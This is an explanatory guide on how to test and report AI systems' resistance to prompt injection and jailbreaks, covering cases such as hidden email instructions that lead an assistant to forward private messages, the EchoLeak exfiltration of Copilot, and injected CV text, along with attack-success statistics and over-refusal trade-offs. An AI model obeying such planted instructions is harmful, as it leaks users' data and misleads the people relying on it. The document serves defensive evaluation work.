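# Documenting how vulnerable an AI system is to attack and misuse, and deciding whether to rely on it

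## What security against misuse means for someone who uses an AI system

An office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise an email. Hidden text in the email tells the assistant to collect private messages from the mailbox and forward them to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the messages leave the company while the worker reads an ordinary-looking summary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, uses nearly the same example to explain the danger, with hidden text in an email instructing an agent (an AI system that can take actions with software tools) to send out recent internal communications.

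Attackers already send emails of this kind. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign analysed by Barracuda, which sells email security products. Each email contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient, which led to malware or stolen passwords, and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. If the recipient had overlooked the email, those instructions could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

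Security against misuse is the degree to which an AI system keeps serving its legitimate purpose when someone tries to turn it to a harmful one, whether that is the person typing or an outsider who never touches the system. The user is whoever relies on the system, from one person with a browser assistant to a firm that builds a service on a model. Reliance means acting on a system's output, or letting the system act, without checking everything it does. The office worker does both by believing the summary and giving the assistant access to the mailbox.

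### Safety and security among the properties of a trustworthy system

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that develops measurement methods and technical guidance, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

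- valid and reliable: it does the job intended for it, and goes on doing so under the expected conditions
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

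Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify relying on a system. People may trust a system more or less than those properties justify. Reliance is warranted when the system has the properties that the task and setting require, and the user has good evidence of this. The user must also be able to reasonably accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after all safeguards are in place, given how much harm a failure would do and who would suffer it.

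Safety concerns harm from any cause, while security concerns protection against attackers. NIST, borrowing from an international standard, defines a system as safe if, within stated conditions of use, it does not endanger people's lives or health, their property or the environment. A wrong drug dose is therefore a safety failure even if it results from an honest error. A secure system keeps its information confidential, its behaviour intact and its service available, through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. NIST pairs security with resilience, the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) describes a safe model as one that works robustly and without error, and a secure model as one protected from external threats.

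In practice, security and safety overlap. When someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon, the attack defeats a security mechanism and results in a safety harm. Developers do not consistently distinguish the terms either. Anthropic reports its tests of hidden instructions under the heading "Agentic safety", so a reader who looks only for a chapter on security would miss them.

NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This is literally true for the office worker, since a fluent and accurate summary does not make up for a leaked mailbox. But NIST also qualifies the general rule by noting that the characteristics seldom all apply in every setting, and that some matter more than others depending on the use. An assistant that drafts birthday greetings and has access to nothing can be rather insecure without much consequence.

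### Who attacks and who bears the harm

A jailbreak is input that a user gives an AI system to get help it should refuse. The user is the attacker, and the victims are mostly third parties, such as the people who later receive the malware or the forged document. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the institute's catalogue of attacks on AI, lists "misuse enablement" as a separate goal, alongside the older goals of disrupting a system, corrupting its output and stealing its information. Some jailbreaks work for only one request, but a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many different harmful requests, which makes it worth sharing.

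Misuse can also harm the organisation that relies on the AI system. A firm that puts a chatbot on its website is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, and the people who type into the chatbot are strangers. Besides seeking forbidden answers, they may try to extract the firm's confidential instructions to the chatbot or, as Vassilev and colleagues note, to reach the databases behind it.

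In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the system reads, and the system follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker doesn't need an account or access to the assistant, only a way to get text to it, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in many cases the person harmed is the system's primary user. They trace the weakness to a basic feature of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel and so can't reliably tell a command from a passage that merely contains one. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which text that a visitor enters on a website runs as a database command.

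Besides stealing mail, planted instructions can falsify a summary, steer a shopper to a fraudulent product or tell an assistant that it may not use its search function. Mascellino lists several cases from Barracuda. In one, an invoice email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. In another, a CV contained hidden text instructing a screening tool to rate the candidate ten out of ten, which would have harmed both the employer using the tool and the other applicants. Attackers also don't have to pick a victim. Anthropic points out that a single text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

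Terminology varies between documents. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that use planted instructions "indirect prompt injection" and use "direct prompt injection" for some attacks by the user, including jailbreaks. A reader who sees only "prompt injection" in a developer's report should therefore check who the attacker is.

Other attacks target the model itself. In data poisoning, an attacker adds material to the model's training data, for example so that a particular phrase later makes it give answers it would otherwise refuse to give, or so that a coding model suggests insecure code. An attacker can also offer a ready-made model with a hidden flaw, and Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which such flaws survived further training by the firm that adopted the model. Theft of a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, hurts the developer first but can later hurt the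 public, because someone who controls the parameters can train the model to stop refusing requests. An individual user can do little about any of these attacks, but a firm choosing a model can at least find out where it came from.

The same person may have good reason to care about one of these weaknesses and hardly any to care about another. If an accountant lets a browser assistant read clients' emails, prompt injection threatens the clients and the accountant's livelihood. Whether a stranger could talk the same assistant into writing malware matters to the accountant as a member of the public, but has little bearing on the decision to connect the mailbox. A school that gives pupils a chatbot with access only to the school's own pages has more reason to worry about jailbreaks, because every pupil can attempt one, while outsiders have few places to plant malicious instructions. Protection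 against jailbreaks can even be a drawback for some users, because it can lead to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. This most affects people whose ordinary work resembles wrongdoing, such as a security specialist who tests a client's website for holes.

### A model and the products built on it

A model is the trained network that turns input into output. A product is the model plus what a company adds to it: standing instructions (the system prompt), access to data, tools, and safeguards. A safeguard is a protection added around the model, such as a classifier that blocks requests or a check before an action. Many published tests examine models rather than the products people use, and a product can be more or less vulnerable than its model.

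Safeguards can make a product more secure than the model it runs on. When Anthropic had attackers plant instructions for Claude Opus 5 in a browser, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against the model with step-by-step reasoning on and no safeguards, and none succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards. The system prompt also affects how the model behaves. Reviewers at Anthropic found that the model's answers about self-harm sometimes went into too much detail, mainly when they used the programming interface without a system prompt. The company changed the instructions on claude.ai, its chat site, and encouraged outside developers to add comparable protections to their products. If a developer doesn't add them, customers get the same model with weaker protections, and they can't tell this from the model's name.

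A product can also add weaknesses of its own, as did Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how one crafted email could have made Copilot disclose internal data. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, only to ask Copilot an ordinary question later that led it to draw on the email. The attack got past each of Microsoft's several protections in turn by exploiting how the product mixed outside mail with internal files, how it displayed answers and which connections it allowed. A test of the model alone would therefore have missed most of the attack. The security firm Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, stating that it had no evidence of exploitation.

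Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection leading to concrete data theft from a production system. But the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He says the danger arises whenever a system combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. Looking for these three conditions is a useful first check for a non-specialist because it requires no knowledge of the model. A chatbot without access to private files has little to leak, but the same model connected to a mailbox and a web browser meets all three conditions.

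Removing one of them reduces the danger and usually some of the usefulness. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep external communications out of Copilot in certain contexts, though Copilot may then overlook relevant information. Security also depends heavily on the surface, the setting in which a system meets untrusted content or acts, such as a browser, a code repository or an inbox. One product may have several surfaces, and a good result on one does not apply to the others.

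### Why average performance says little about the worst case

Accuracy describes how a system performs on typical input. If an assistant summarises 99 of 100 reports correctly, the user can expect roughly that rate on similar reports, because nobody is choosing the reports to make it fail. An attacker, however, looks for an input that makes the system fail and reuses it, ignoring the inputs the system handles correctly.

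A success rate that would be excellent for accuracy can be poor for security when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose an assistant ignores the planted instructions in 999 of every 1,000 hostile emails. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from failures does better than the formula predicts, while one who repeats the same failed trick may do worse. Anthropic adds that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection.

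Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to resist attack poorly, and that systems optimised for resistance may lose accuracy. They add that new defences often look powerful until someone tries an attack the designers did not foresee.

Evidence about security therefore has to come with a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how many tries they get. Reddy and Gujral give one for EchoLeak, in which an outsider wants internal information and cannot query Copilot, but can email an employee who uses it at least occasionally. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks prepared in advance, while in an adaptive test the attacker changes the attack in response to what the system does. Anthropic warns that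 fixed sets "can provide a false sense of security", since a model may withstand the known attacks but fail against a new one. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or of test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. A figure is hard to interpret unless it is clear whether it counts attempts or scenarios.

### The documents a user may meet

Information about these weaknesses reaches users, if at all, through documents that developers and deployers write for quite different readers.

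| Document | What it contains | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | A structured description of one model: intended use, training, performance, known limits | A developer choosing a model to build on |
| System card | The developer's report, published with a model or product, on its abilities, tests and safeguards | Specialists: researchers, officials, and technical staff at deployers |
| Instructions for use | How to set up, operate and supervise a system, and within what limits | The deployer |
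| In-product label | A short notice or warning on the screen | The person about to use a feature |
| Security advisory | A notice of one specific flaw: how severe it is and whether customers must act | Administrators and security staff |

The names "model card" and "system card" are only a rough guide to what the documents contain. Puhlfürß and colleagues compared ten model cards with 26 guidelines on ethics and AI and found that the guidelines often recommend describing security measures, but the cards rarely do. The sample was small and included cards that earlier studies had praised. Model cards also cover only the model, so a reader who wants to know about the product built around it needs a document that covers the whole system. System cards partly meet this need, but few people who use a browser assistant will read them. The one for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, and Anthropic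 gives its overall view of the most serious risks in a separate Risk Report, which covers all its models and is just as unlikely to be read by these users.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is a short advisory about another leak in Copilot, a year after EchoLeak. It rates the flaw as critical on Microsoft's own scale and 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, a common industry scale, and records no exploitation. Customers have nothing to do, because Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and published the notice for transparency. The advisory gives administrators what they need, but it doesn't explain what an employee stood to lose. Press coverage, such as The Next Web's, reported the security firm Varonis's finding that one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files.

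## Testing resistance to prompt injection and reporting the result

In each scenario of a prompt injection test, the tester gives the system an ordinary task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and places hostile text where the system will read it during the task. The tester decides in advance what counts as success for the attacker, such as getting a certain file off the computer. An attempt is one run of the scenario with one version of the hostile text. After each attempt, a person or a program checks whether the attack succeeded. When the attack success rate is calculated over scenarios instead of attempts, a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

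### Stating the scope

Before testing, the tester should write down the attacker's goal, access and number of tries, the surface being tested, the exact model version, the settings, and which safeguards are on. Changing any of these can change the result completely. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced several times, illustrates this. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking, which means it reasons step by step before it acts.

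| Surface | Safeguards | Success with 1 attempt | Success within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical desktop | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical desktop | On | 9.7% | 57.1% |

In the coding tests the model worked in a programming environment, while in the desktop tests it operated a graphical screen as a person would. The last column gives the share of the attacker's goals that were achieved at least once in 200 attempts. VentureBeat, a technology news site, pointed out at the time that neither OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 nor Google's for Gemini 3 gave rates by surface or for repeated attempts.

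A buyer who saw only the coding row would conclude that Opus 4.6 was immune to prompt injection, and one who saw only the single-attempt column would estimate the desktop risk at less than a quarter of a persistent attacker's success rate. Safeguards reduced that rate, but the attacker still reached more than half of the goals.

Some of the difference between the coding and desktop results may, however, come from the attackers, because Anthropic mentions a stronger attacker only for the desktop test. Anthropic and the security firm Gray Swan prepared that attacker because Opus 4.5, the previous model, had already scored 0% on the older desktop test with extended thinking. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also scored 0% on the desktop against the older attacker, even after 200 attempts, but with the same settings it scored 78.6% against the stronger one. A scope statement therefore has to identify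 the attacker as well as the number of attempts.

The attacker's access matters just as much. In the desktop test, Anthropic made the planted text always discoverable and kept the scenarios simple. It expects lower rates in real deployments, where tasks are more complex and attackers have fewer advantages. Anthropic calls the threat model in its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 deliberately permissive. The attacker may practise on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target has set up its system.

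Extended thinking can make a model more resistant to prompt injection on one surface and less resistant on another. In the July tests, without safeguards, planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5, in 7.03% of coding attempts with thinking on and 17.44% with it off. In a browser, the success rate was 31.5% with thinking on and 17.8% with it off. A deployer who turned thinking on everywhere because of the coding result would have made the browser assistant easier to attack.

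"With safeguards" can refer to several configurations. Many of Anthropic's products use probes, which inspect whatever a tool returns and flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Some also offer auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. For the browser tests of Opus 5, Anthropic ran the model in Claude Cowork, its agent product for office work, once with no safeguards and once with auto mode. Cowork always uses the probes, even when auto mode is off, but Anthropic left out the configuration with probes alone because it wanted to compare the bare model with its safest setup. As a result, there is no browser figure for people who use Cowork without auto mode. Their risk presumably lies between the two published results.

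**Model version.** A product's name does not always identify the model that answers a request. Some of Anthropic's safeguards against misuse pass requests to an older model. For Opus 5, that model is Opus 4.8, which was far easier to attack in the browser tests. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 worked against the fallback model. Two names can also refer to the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, and that Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A test report should therefore identify the model, the safeguards, and any fallback model that may have answered instead.

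A result also becomes out of date when the developer replaces the model. Anthropic has released Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 since the Opus 5 tests, and the earlier figures don't apply to any of them. A new model may well be more resistant. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick and repetitive work, is much better at this than its predecessor. But a user still needs to know how often attacks succeed, since a large improvement on a poor starting point can still leave a poor result.

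A model can have a weakness on a surface that wasn't tested, as Claude Opus 5.5 shows. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. In the system card, also published on September 22, Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it published, but that the model is more likely than previous ones to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) says this regression occurs with text that staff paste into the conversation themselves, and Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists pasted text among the changes from Opus 5.

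The improvement and the regression are compatible because Anthropic's Opus 5 card defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results, which are the pages, emails or files that the agent fetches itself. If an employee pastes a supplier's email into the chat, the same malicious text arrives in the user's own message. The attacker and the possible harm are the same, but a test that covers only tool results misses the attack. A firm whose staff routinely paste in outside documents needs to test pasted text separately.

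Attackers can also inject prompts through files stored on the user's computer. VentureBeat reports that days after Cowork's launch, researchers at the security firm PromptArmor placed a file with hidden instructions in a folder connected to the agent and obtained confidential documents. The attack worked against Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5, which was then Anthropic's most capable model. The folder's owner could have learned very little about this risk from a good result in browser tests.

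### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Once the scope is settled, the tester has to choose between a static test and an adaptive one. The best evidence on how much this choice matters is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. The paper examines 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, ranging from extra prompt instructions to special training of the model. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

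Nasr and colleagues then attacked each defence with methods chosen to suit it. Some methods used a program that generated an attack and revised it based on the result. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. All 12 defences failed, and attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences were designed to keep the model focused on the user's request. Fixed attacks from a public test set had success rates as low as 1% against these two, but attacks adapted by a program succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The competition participants found 443 successful attacks against the same two defences.

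A fixed set of attacks gives a misleadingly low success rate because it contains published attacks that worked on earlier systems. A developer can block those attacks, for example by training on them, without removing the underlying weakness, and a small variation may then get through. Nasr and colleagues also criticise tests that appear adaptive but run a general-purpose attack program with little computation and don't adapt it to the defence being tested.

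The results have limits. The researchers assumed an attacker with ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. They tested each defence on its own, while commercial products often combine several. They followed each original paper's evaluation method, and these methods differ, so the attack success rates cannot be used to rank the defences. The study is strong evidence against accepting a low rate from a static test, but it does not give the probability that a criminal will break a particular product.

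How much an adaptive test exaggerates the real danger depends largely on whether attackers can practise beforehand. An outsider attacking a firm's custom-built assistant may know neither its instructions nor its tools, and each failed attempt may alert someone. Anthropic's argument that its threat model is generous to the attacker is persuasive in this case, but less so for a product that anyone can buy. There, the attacker can open an account, refine the hostile text in private over hundreds of attempts, and send the victim only the version that works, so the victim's security team sees only one attempt.

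Static tests are still useful for narrower purposes. They are repeatable and take few resources to run, so a developer can run one after every update to see whether an old weakness has returned. A shared set such as Gray Swan's benchmark also tests different models against the same attacks. A bad result is concerning because it means that attacks already in circulation work. A good result is much less informative, especially when the test has become too easy, and Anthropic reports that its models have reached the ceiling of most public injection benchmarks.

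Tests labelled "adaptive" also differ in how much the attacker adapts. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on desktop and coding tasks with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. In the desktop test, Shade refined its attacks directly against the test cases. In the coding test, Shade had already trained on the same scenarios against a previous set of models, and Anthropic then used the finished attacker on the new models. The coding test was therefore partly static for Opus 5, and an attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

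The transfer also affects the comparison with the older model. In coding, without safeguards and with thinking on, the attack success rate fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. Anthropic does not name the models that Shade's attacks were developed against. If Opus 4.8 was one of them, some of the apparent improvement may reflect attacks better suited to the old model than to the new one. This problem affects the desktop test less, and the rate there fell by a similar factor, from 7.14% to 0.54%. Much of the improvement is therefore probably real.

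Anthropic tested browser use with attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 environments that it had kept out of the model's training. It calls this test adaptive too, but it doesn't say whether the red-teamers wrote their attacks against Opus 5 or earlier models. Previous cards also included results from a live bug bounty, in which outside participants attacked the latest model. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published the card.

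Developers keep strengthening their attackers, so figures from successive cards are not directly comparable. In February, Shade broke none of the coding scenarios with Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts. In July, it broke 13 of 40 with Opus 5. These results do not necessarily mean that Anthropic's models became less secure, because Gray Swan designed Shade to improve continually and Anthropic describes the attacker's preparation differently in the two cards. A reader can better judge progress from a card in which the developer ran the old and new models through the same test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

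### Counting attempts and scenarios

In the coding test of Opus 5, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in all. With thinking on and safeguards off, about 45 attempts (0.56%) succeeded, and they broke 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%) at least once. Both percentages are correct, so a developer who wanted to reassure customers could quote 0.56%, while a critic could quote 32.5%.

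The formula behind the earlier example of 1,000 hostile emails links the two. If *k* independent attempts each succeed with probability *p*, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and therefore

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.0056 and *k* = 200, this comes to 1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰, or about 67%. If every attempt in every scenario had the same independent chance of success, the attacker should have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios. It broke 13, a difference too large to be due to chance.

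The explanation is that the successes were concentrated in the 13 broken scenarios, which averaged three or four each, while the other 27 had none. Such an uneven distribution lowers the number of broken scenarios. Suppose an attempt succeeds 2% of the time in one scenario and never in another. The average rate is 1%, for which the formula gives an 87% chance of breaking a scenario in 200 attempts. But the attacker almost certainly breaks the first scenario and never breaks the second, so the share of broken scenarios is about half.

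Attempts within a scenario may also depend on one another. An attacker that finds an attack that works will probably try close variants of it, which adds successes in a scenario that is already broken. Both this effect and differences between scenarios produce the same clustering, and the published totals are not enough to separate them.

Opus 4.8 is a more extreme case. In coding with thinking on, 7.03% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one successful attempt in each of the 40 scenarios, but in 17 of them all 200 attempts failed. The table below compares the prediction with the outcome for Opus 5 on all three surfaces, with thinking on. The safeguards in the last column are the probes for coding and the desktop, and auto mode for the browser.

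| Surface | Test size | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Broken if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | about 27 | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Desktop | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | about 9 | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
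| Browser | 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | about 41 | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

The success rate per attempt is nearly the same for coding and the desktop, but the attacker broke about a third of the coding scenarios and only one desktop scenario. All of the roughly 15 desktop successes occurred in that scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. The average would understate the risk to someone whose daily work resembled it. At the average rate of 0.54%, ten attempts would give an attacker about a 5% chance of success, but at 7.5% the chance is 54%. Successes were even more concentrated in the browser, where the attacker succeeded in more than 40% of all attempts in the 11 scenarios that it broke.

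The more useful rate depends on how an attack would reach the user. If someone plants one text on a public page that thousands of agents visit, the attempt-level rate is the better guide to how many of them will follow it. If someone is targeting one firm and can keep sending new emails, the scenario-level rate is more relevant, provided that the test used a realistic number of attempts. A firm that uses an agent for a single workflow, such as processing invoices, effectively has one scenario. It can't tell from the totals whether its workflow resembles the 27 coding scenarios in which every attack failed or the 13 in which at least one succeeded, so it would learn more from testing that workflow than from either rate.

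Both rates describe what happens once the system has encountered hostile text, not the probability that a user will suffer an attack. Most emails and web pages contain no hostile text. To estimate the number of incidents, a deployer also needs to know how often its system encounters such text.

Testers should check the denominator for the same reason. An agent that fails to reach a hostile page can't obey the instructions on it, so it may appear secure only because it navigates badly. In the browser tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic avoided this by counting only the planted texts that the model had viewed. For Opus 5, it chose environments in which the model always viewed them. Testers who count every planted text, whether or not the system saw it, will get a lower attack success rate from the same behaviour.

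The definition of success can distort the rate in a similar way. If a tester checks only whether the agent mentioned the planted instruction, an agent that warns its user about the attack may count as having fallen for it. In its browser tests, Anthropic had a program verify inside the environment whether the attack had worked. Nasr and colleagues inspected all of their successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely exploited a fault in the scoring.

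### Giving the uncertainty

With auto mode on, none of the attacks in the 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Opus 5. A result of zero does not establish that the true rate is zero, because a small enough risk can easily fail to show up in 129 scenarios. The test does limit how large the risk could plausibly be. Let *p* be the probability that the attacker breaks a new scenario of the same kind within ten attempts. The probability of seeing no broken scenario among 129 is then (1 − *p*)¹²⁹. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

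(1 − *p*)¹²⁹ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023

If the true rate were higher than about 2.3%, a test of 129 scenarios would have less than a one in twenty chance of recording no successful attacks. A quick way to estimate this bound is to divide three by the number of scenarios, which here gives 3/129, or about 2.3%. Stronger claims need much larger tests. To lower the bound to 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 scenarios without a single success.

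The scenario is a safer unit for this calculation than the attempt, because the ten attempts in each scenario are not independent. In the results without safeguards, successes clustered within scenarios, so ten failures in one scenario are much weaker evidence about the next scenario than ten failures in ten different ones. Using all 1,290 attempts would give 3/1,290, or only about 0.23%, but that calculation assumes the attempts are independent.

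The bound also depends on the 129 scenarios being a fair sample of what the user wants to know about. It accounts for bad luck in drawing the sample, but not for kinds of attack missing from it. For the same reason, the bound does not extend to other surfaces, weaker safeguards or an attacker with 1,000 attempts.

A second result of zero, from another Anthropic product, shows that this caution is necessary. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a test it commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and made 720 attempts on its coding agent, Claude Code, in auto mode. None succeeded against Opus 5 or two other Claude models. The same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 4.1% of such scenarios.

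On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a new attack on the same agent, with Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack worked in three of five runs in its main form, and in three of five and four of five runs in two versions of a variant. Rehberger cautioned that these were small samples and not a general success rate. Still, three successes in five runs would be very unlikely if the true rate for that attack were 4%. The two results are consistent because the commissioned test's 72 scenarios did not represent this attack, so the test's bound did not apply to it.

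The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was less careful with the browser result, presenting the zero as a big deal given that OpenAI had conceded in December that the problem might never be fully solved. The result is impressive, but the previous model did almost as well with auto mode on. In that configuration, the safest for both models, the attacker broke one of the 129 scenarios with Opus 4.8 and none with Opus 5. The upper bounds on the success rate are about 3.6% and 2.3%, so the test barely distinguishes the two. Without safeguards, the attacker broke 81 scenarios with Opus 4.8 and 11 with Opus 5. The model had improved a great deal, but auto mode had already stopped nearly everything in this test with the weaker model.

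Small differences between nonzero results need the same scepticism. In the desktop test without thinking, the success rate against Opus 5 was 0.39% with no safeguards and 0.43% with the probes on. These rates correspond to 11 and 12 successes in 2,800 attempts. Anthropic points out that the one additional success cannot be distinguished from noise, so the result does not show that the probes made the model easier to attack. If Anthropic repeated the test and the true rate stayed the same, the count would typically move by about three in either direction.

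The same applies to favorable results. With thinking on, the probes appeared to halve the desktop rate, from 0.54% to 0.25%, or from about 15 successes to 7. All of these successes occurred in one scenario, so the comparison is between 15 and 7 successes in 200 attempts, a difference that falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is stronger for coding, where the probes reduced the number of successes from about 45 to about 14 and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4.

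The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added probes to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the attempt-level rate fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. There is no obvious reason why a filter on incoming text would make more scenarios vulnerable, so chance is the more likely explanation. A developer who published only one of these rates could report either a small improvement or a deterioration, depending on which it chose.

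Percentages alone don't show how small these samples are. All the 200-attempt desktop rates in the Opus 4.6 card are multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that 78.6% means 11 of 14 goals and 57.1% means 8 of 14. If so, the apparent benefit of the safeguards after 200 attempts is a difference of three goals. For the 13 of 40 coding scenarios in the Opus 5 test, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 48%. Publishing the counts takes the developer no extra effort and lets readers calculate these intervals.

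Testers should report both the attack success rate and how often safeguards interrupt legitimate work, because users who face constant false alarms may switch a protection off. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from 0.26% to 0.77%, or from one scenario to three out of 389. That increase is statistically weak, and the updated safeguards raised only one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real traffic.

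### A specimen statement

A short statement can report the browser result for Opus 5 with its scope, both rates and the uncertainty. The entry on what the test leaves out is as important as the result, because without it most readers will assume that a good figure applies to the whole product.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Claude Opus 5, final version, running in Claude Cowork |
| Tester and date | Anthropic, the developer; published July 24, 2026 |
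| Surface | Web pages that the agent reads as text or views as screenshots |
| Attacker's goal | To make the agent carry out a planted instruction; a program checks whether it did |
| Attacker's access and tries | Professional red-teamers whose text the agent always sees; 10 attempts per scenario |
| Type of test | Adaptive, according to Anthropic; extent of adaptation to this model unclear |
| Settings | Extended thinking on |
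| Safeguards | Auto mode: probes on incoming content and a classifier on outgoing actions |
| Result | 0 of 1,290 attempts succeeded; 0 of 129 scenarios broken |
| Uncertainty | Up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could be breakable within 10 attempts (95% upper bound) |
| Same test, no safeguards | 3.70% of attempts succeeded; 11 of 129 scenarios broken |
| Outside the test | Cowork with probes but without auto mode; files on the user's computer; text that the user pastes in; new kinds of attack; later models |

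## Testing resistance to deliberate misuse and rating how serious a jailbreak is

In a test of deliberate misuse, the tester plays the user and asks the system for help with something harmful, either openly or with a jailbreak. Developers publish how the system answers plainly harmful requests, how well it resists known jailbreaks and attackers who adapt, and how long outside experts worked without breaking it. These results show how hard the system is to misuse, not how much damage a successful jailbreak could do. Developers and governments had no common way to assess that potential damage when a jailbreak led to the withdrawal of a leading model in June 2026.

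### Harmless answers and over-refusals

The simplest test is to ask the model for something harmful and check its answer. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used requests from 16 areas of its usage policy, in seven languages, and reported the harmless response rate, the share of requests where the answer did not help with the harm. The model can pass by refusing or by steering the user towards something safe. Anthropic also asked harmless questions about the same sensitive subjects and reported the over-refusal rate, the share that the model declined.

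Anthropic ran both tests through its API without a system prompt and in its consumer app with the app's standard system prompt.

| Model | Harmless responses, bare interface | Harmless responses, app | Over-refusals, bare interface | Over-refusals, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
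| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |

Opus 5 helped with 3.66% of the harmful requests on the bare interface and 1.46% in the app. The app's standing instructions probably account for most of this improvement, but the app also always has extended thinking on, while the bare-interface figure averages tests with thinking on and off.

A developer can improve the harmless response rate at the expense of the over-refusal rate, or the reverse. A system that refused everything would have a perfect harmless response rate but be useless. In the app, Sonnet 5 has the best harmless response rate but also by far the highest over-refusal rate. On the bare interface, Opus 5 helps with harmful requests somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 but wrongly refuses only about a quarter as often, so someone who saw just one of these rates would misjudge the change between the two models.

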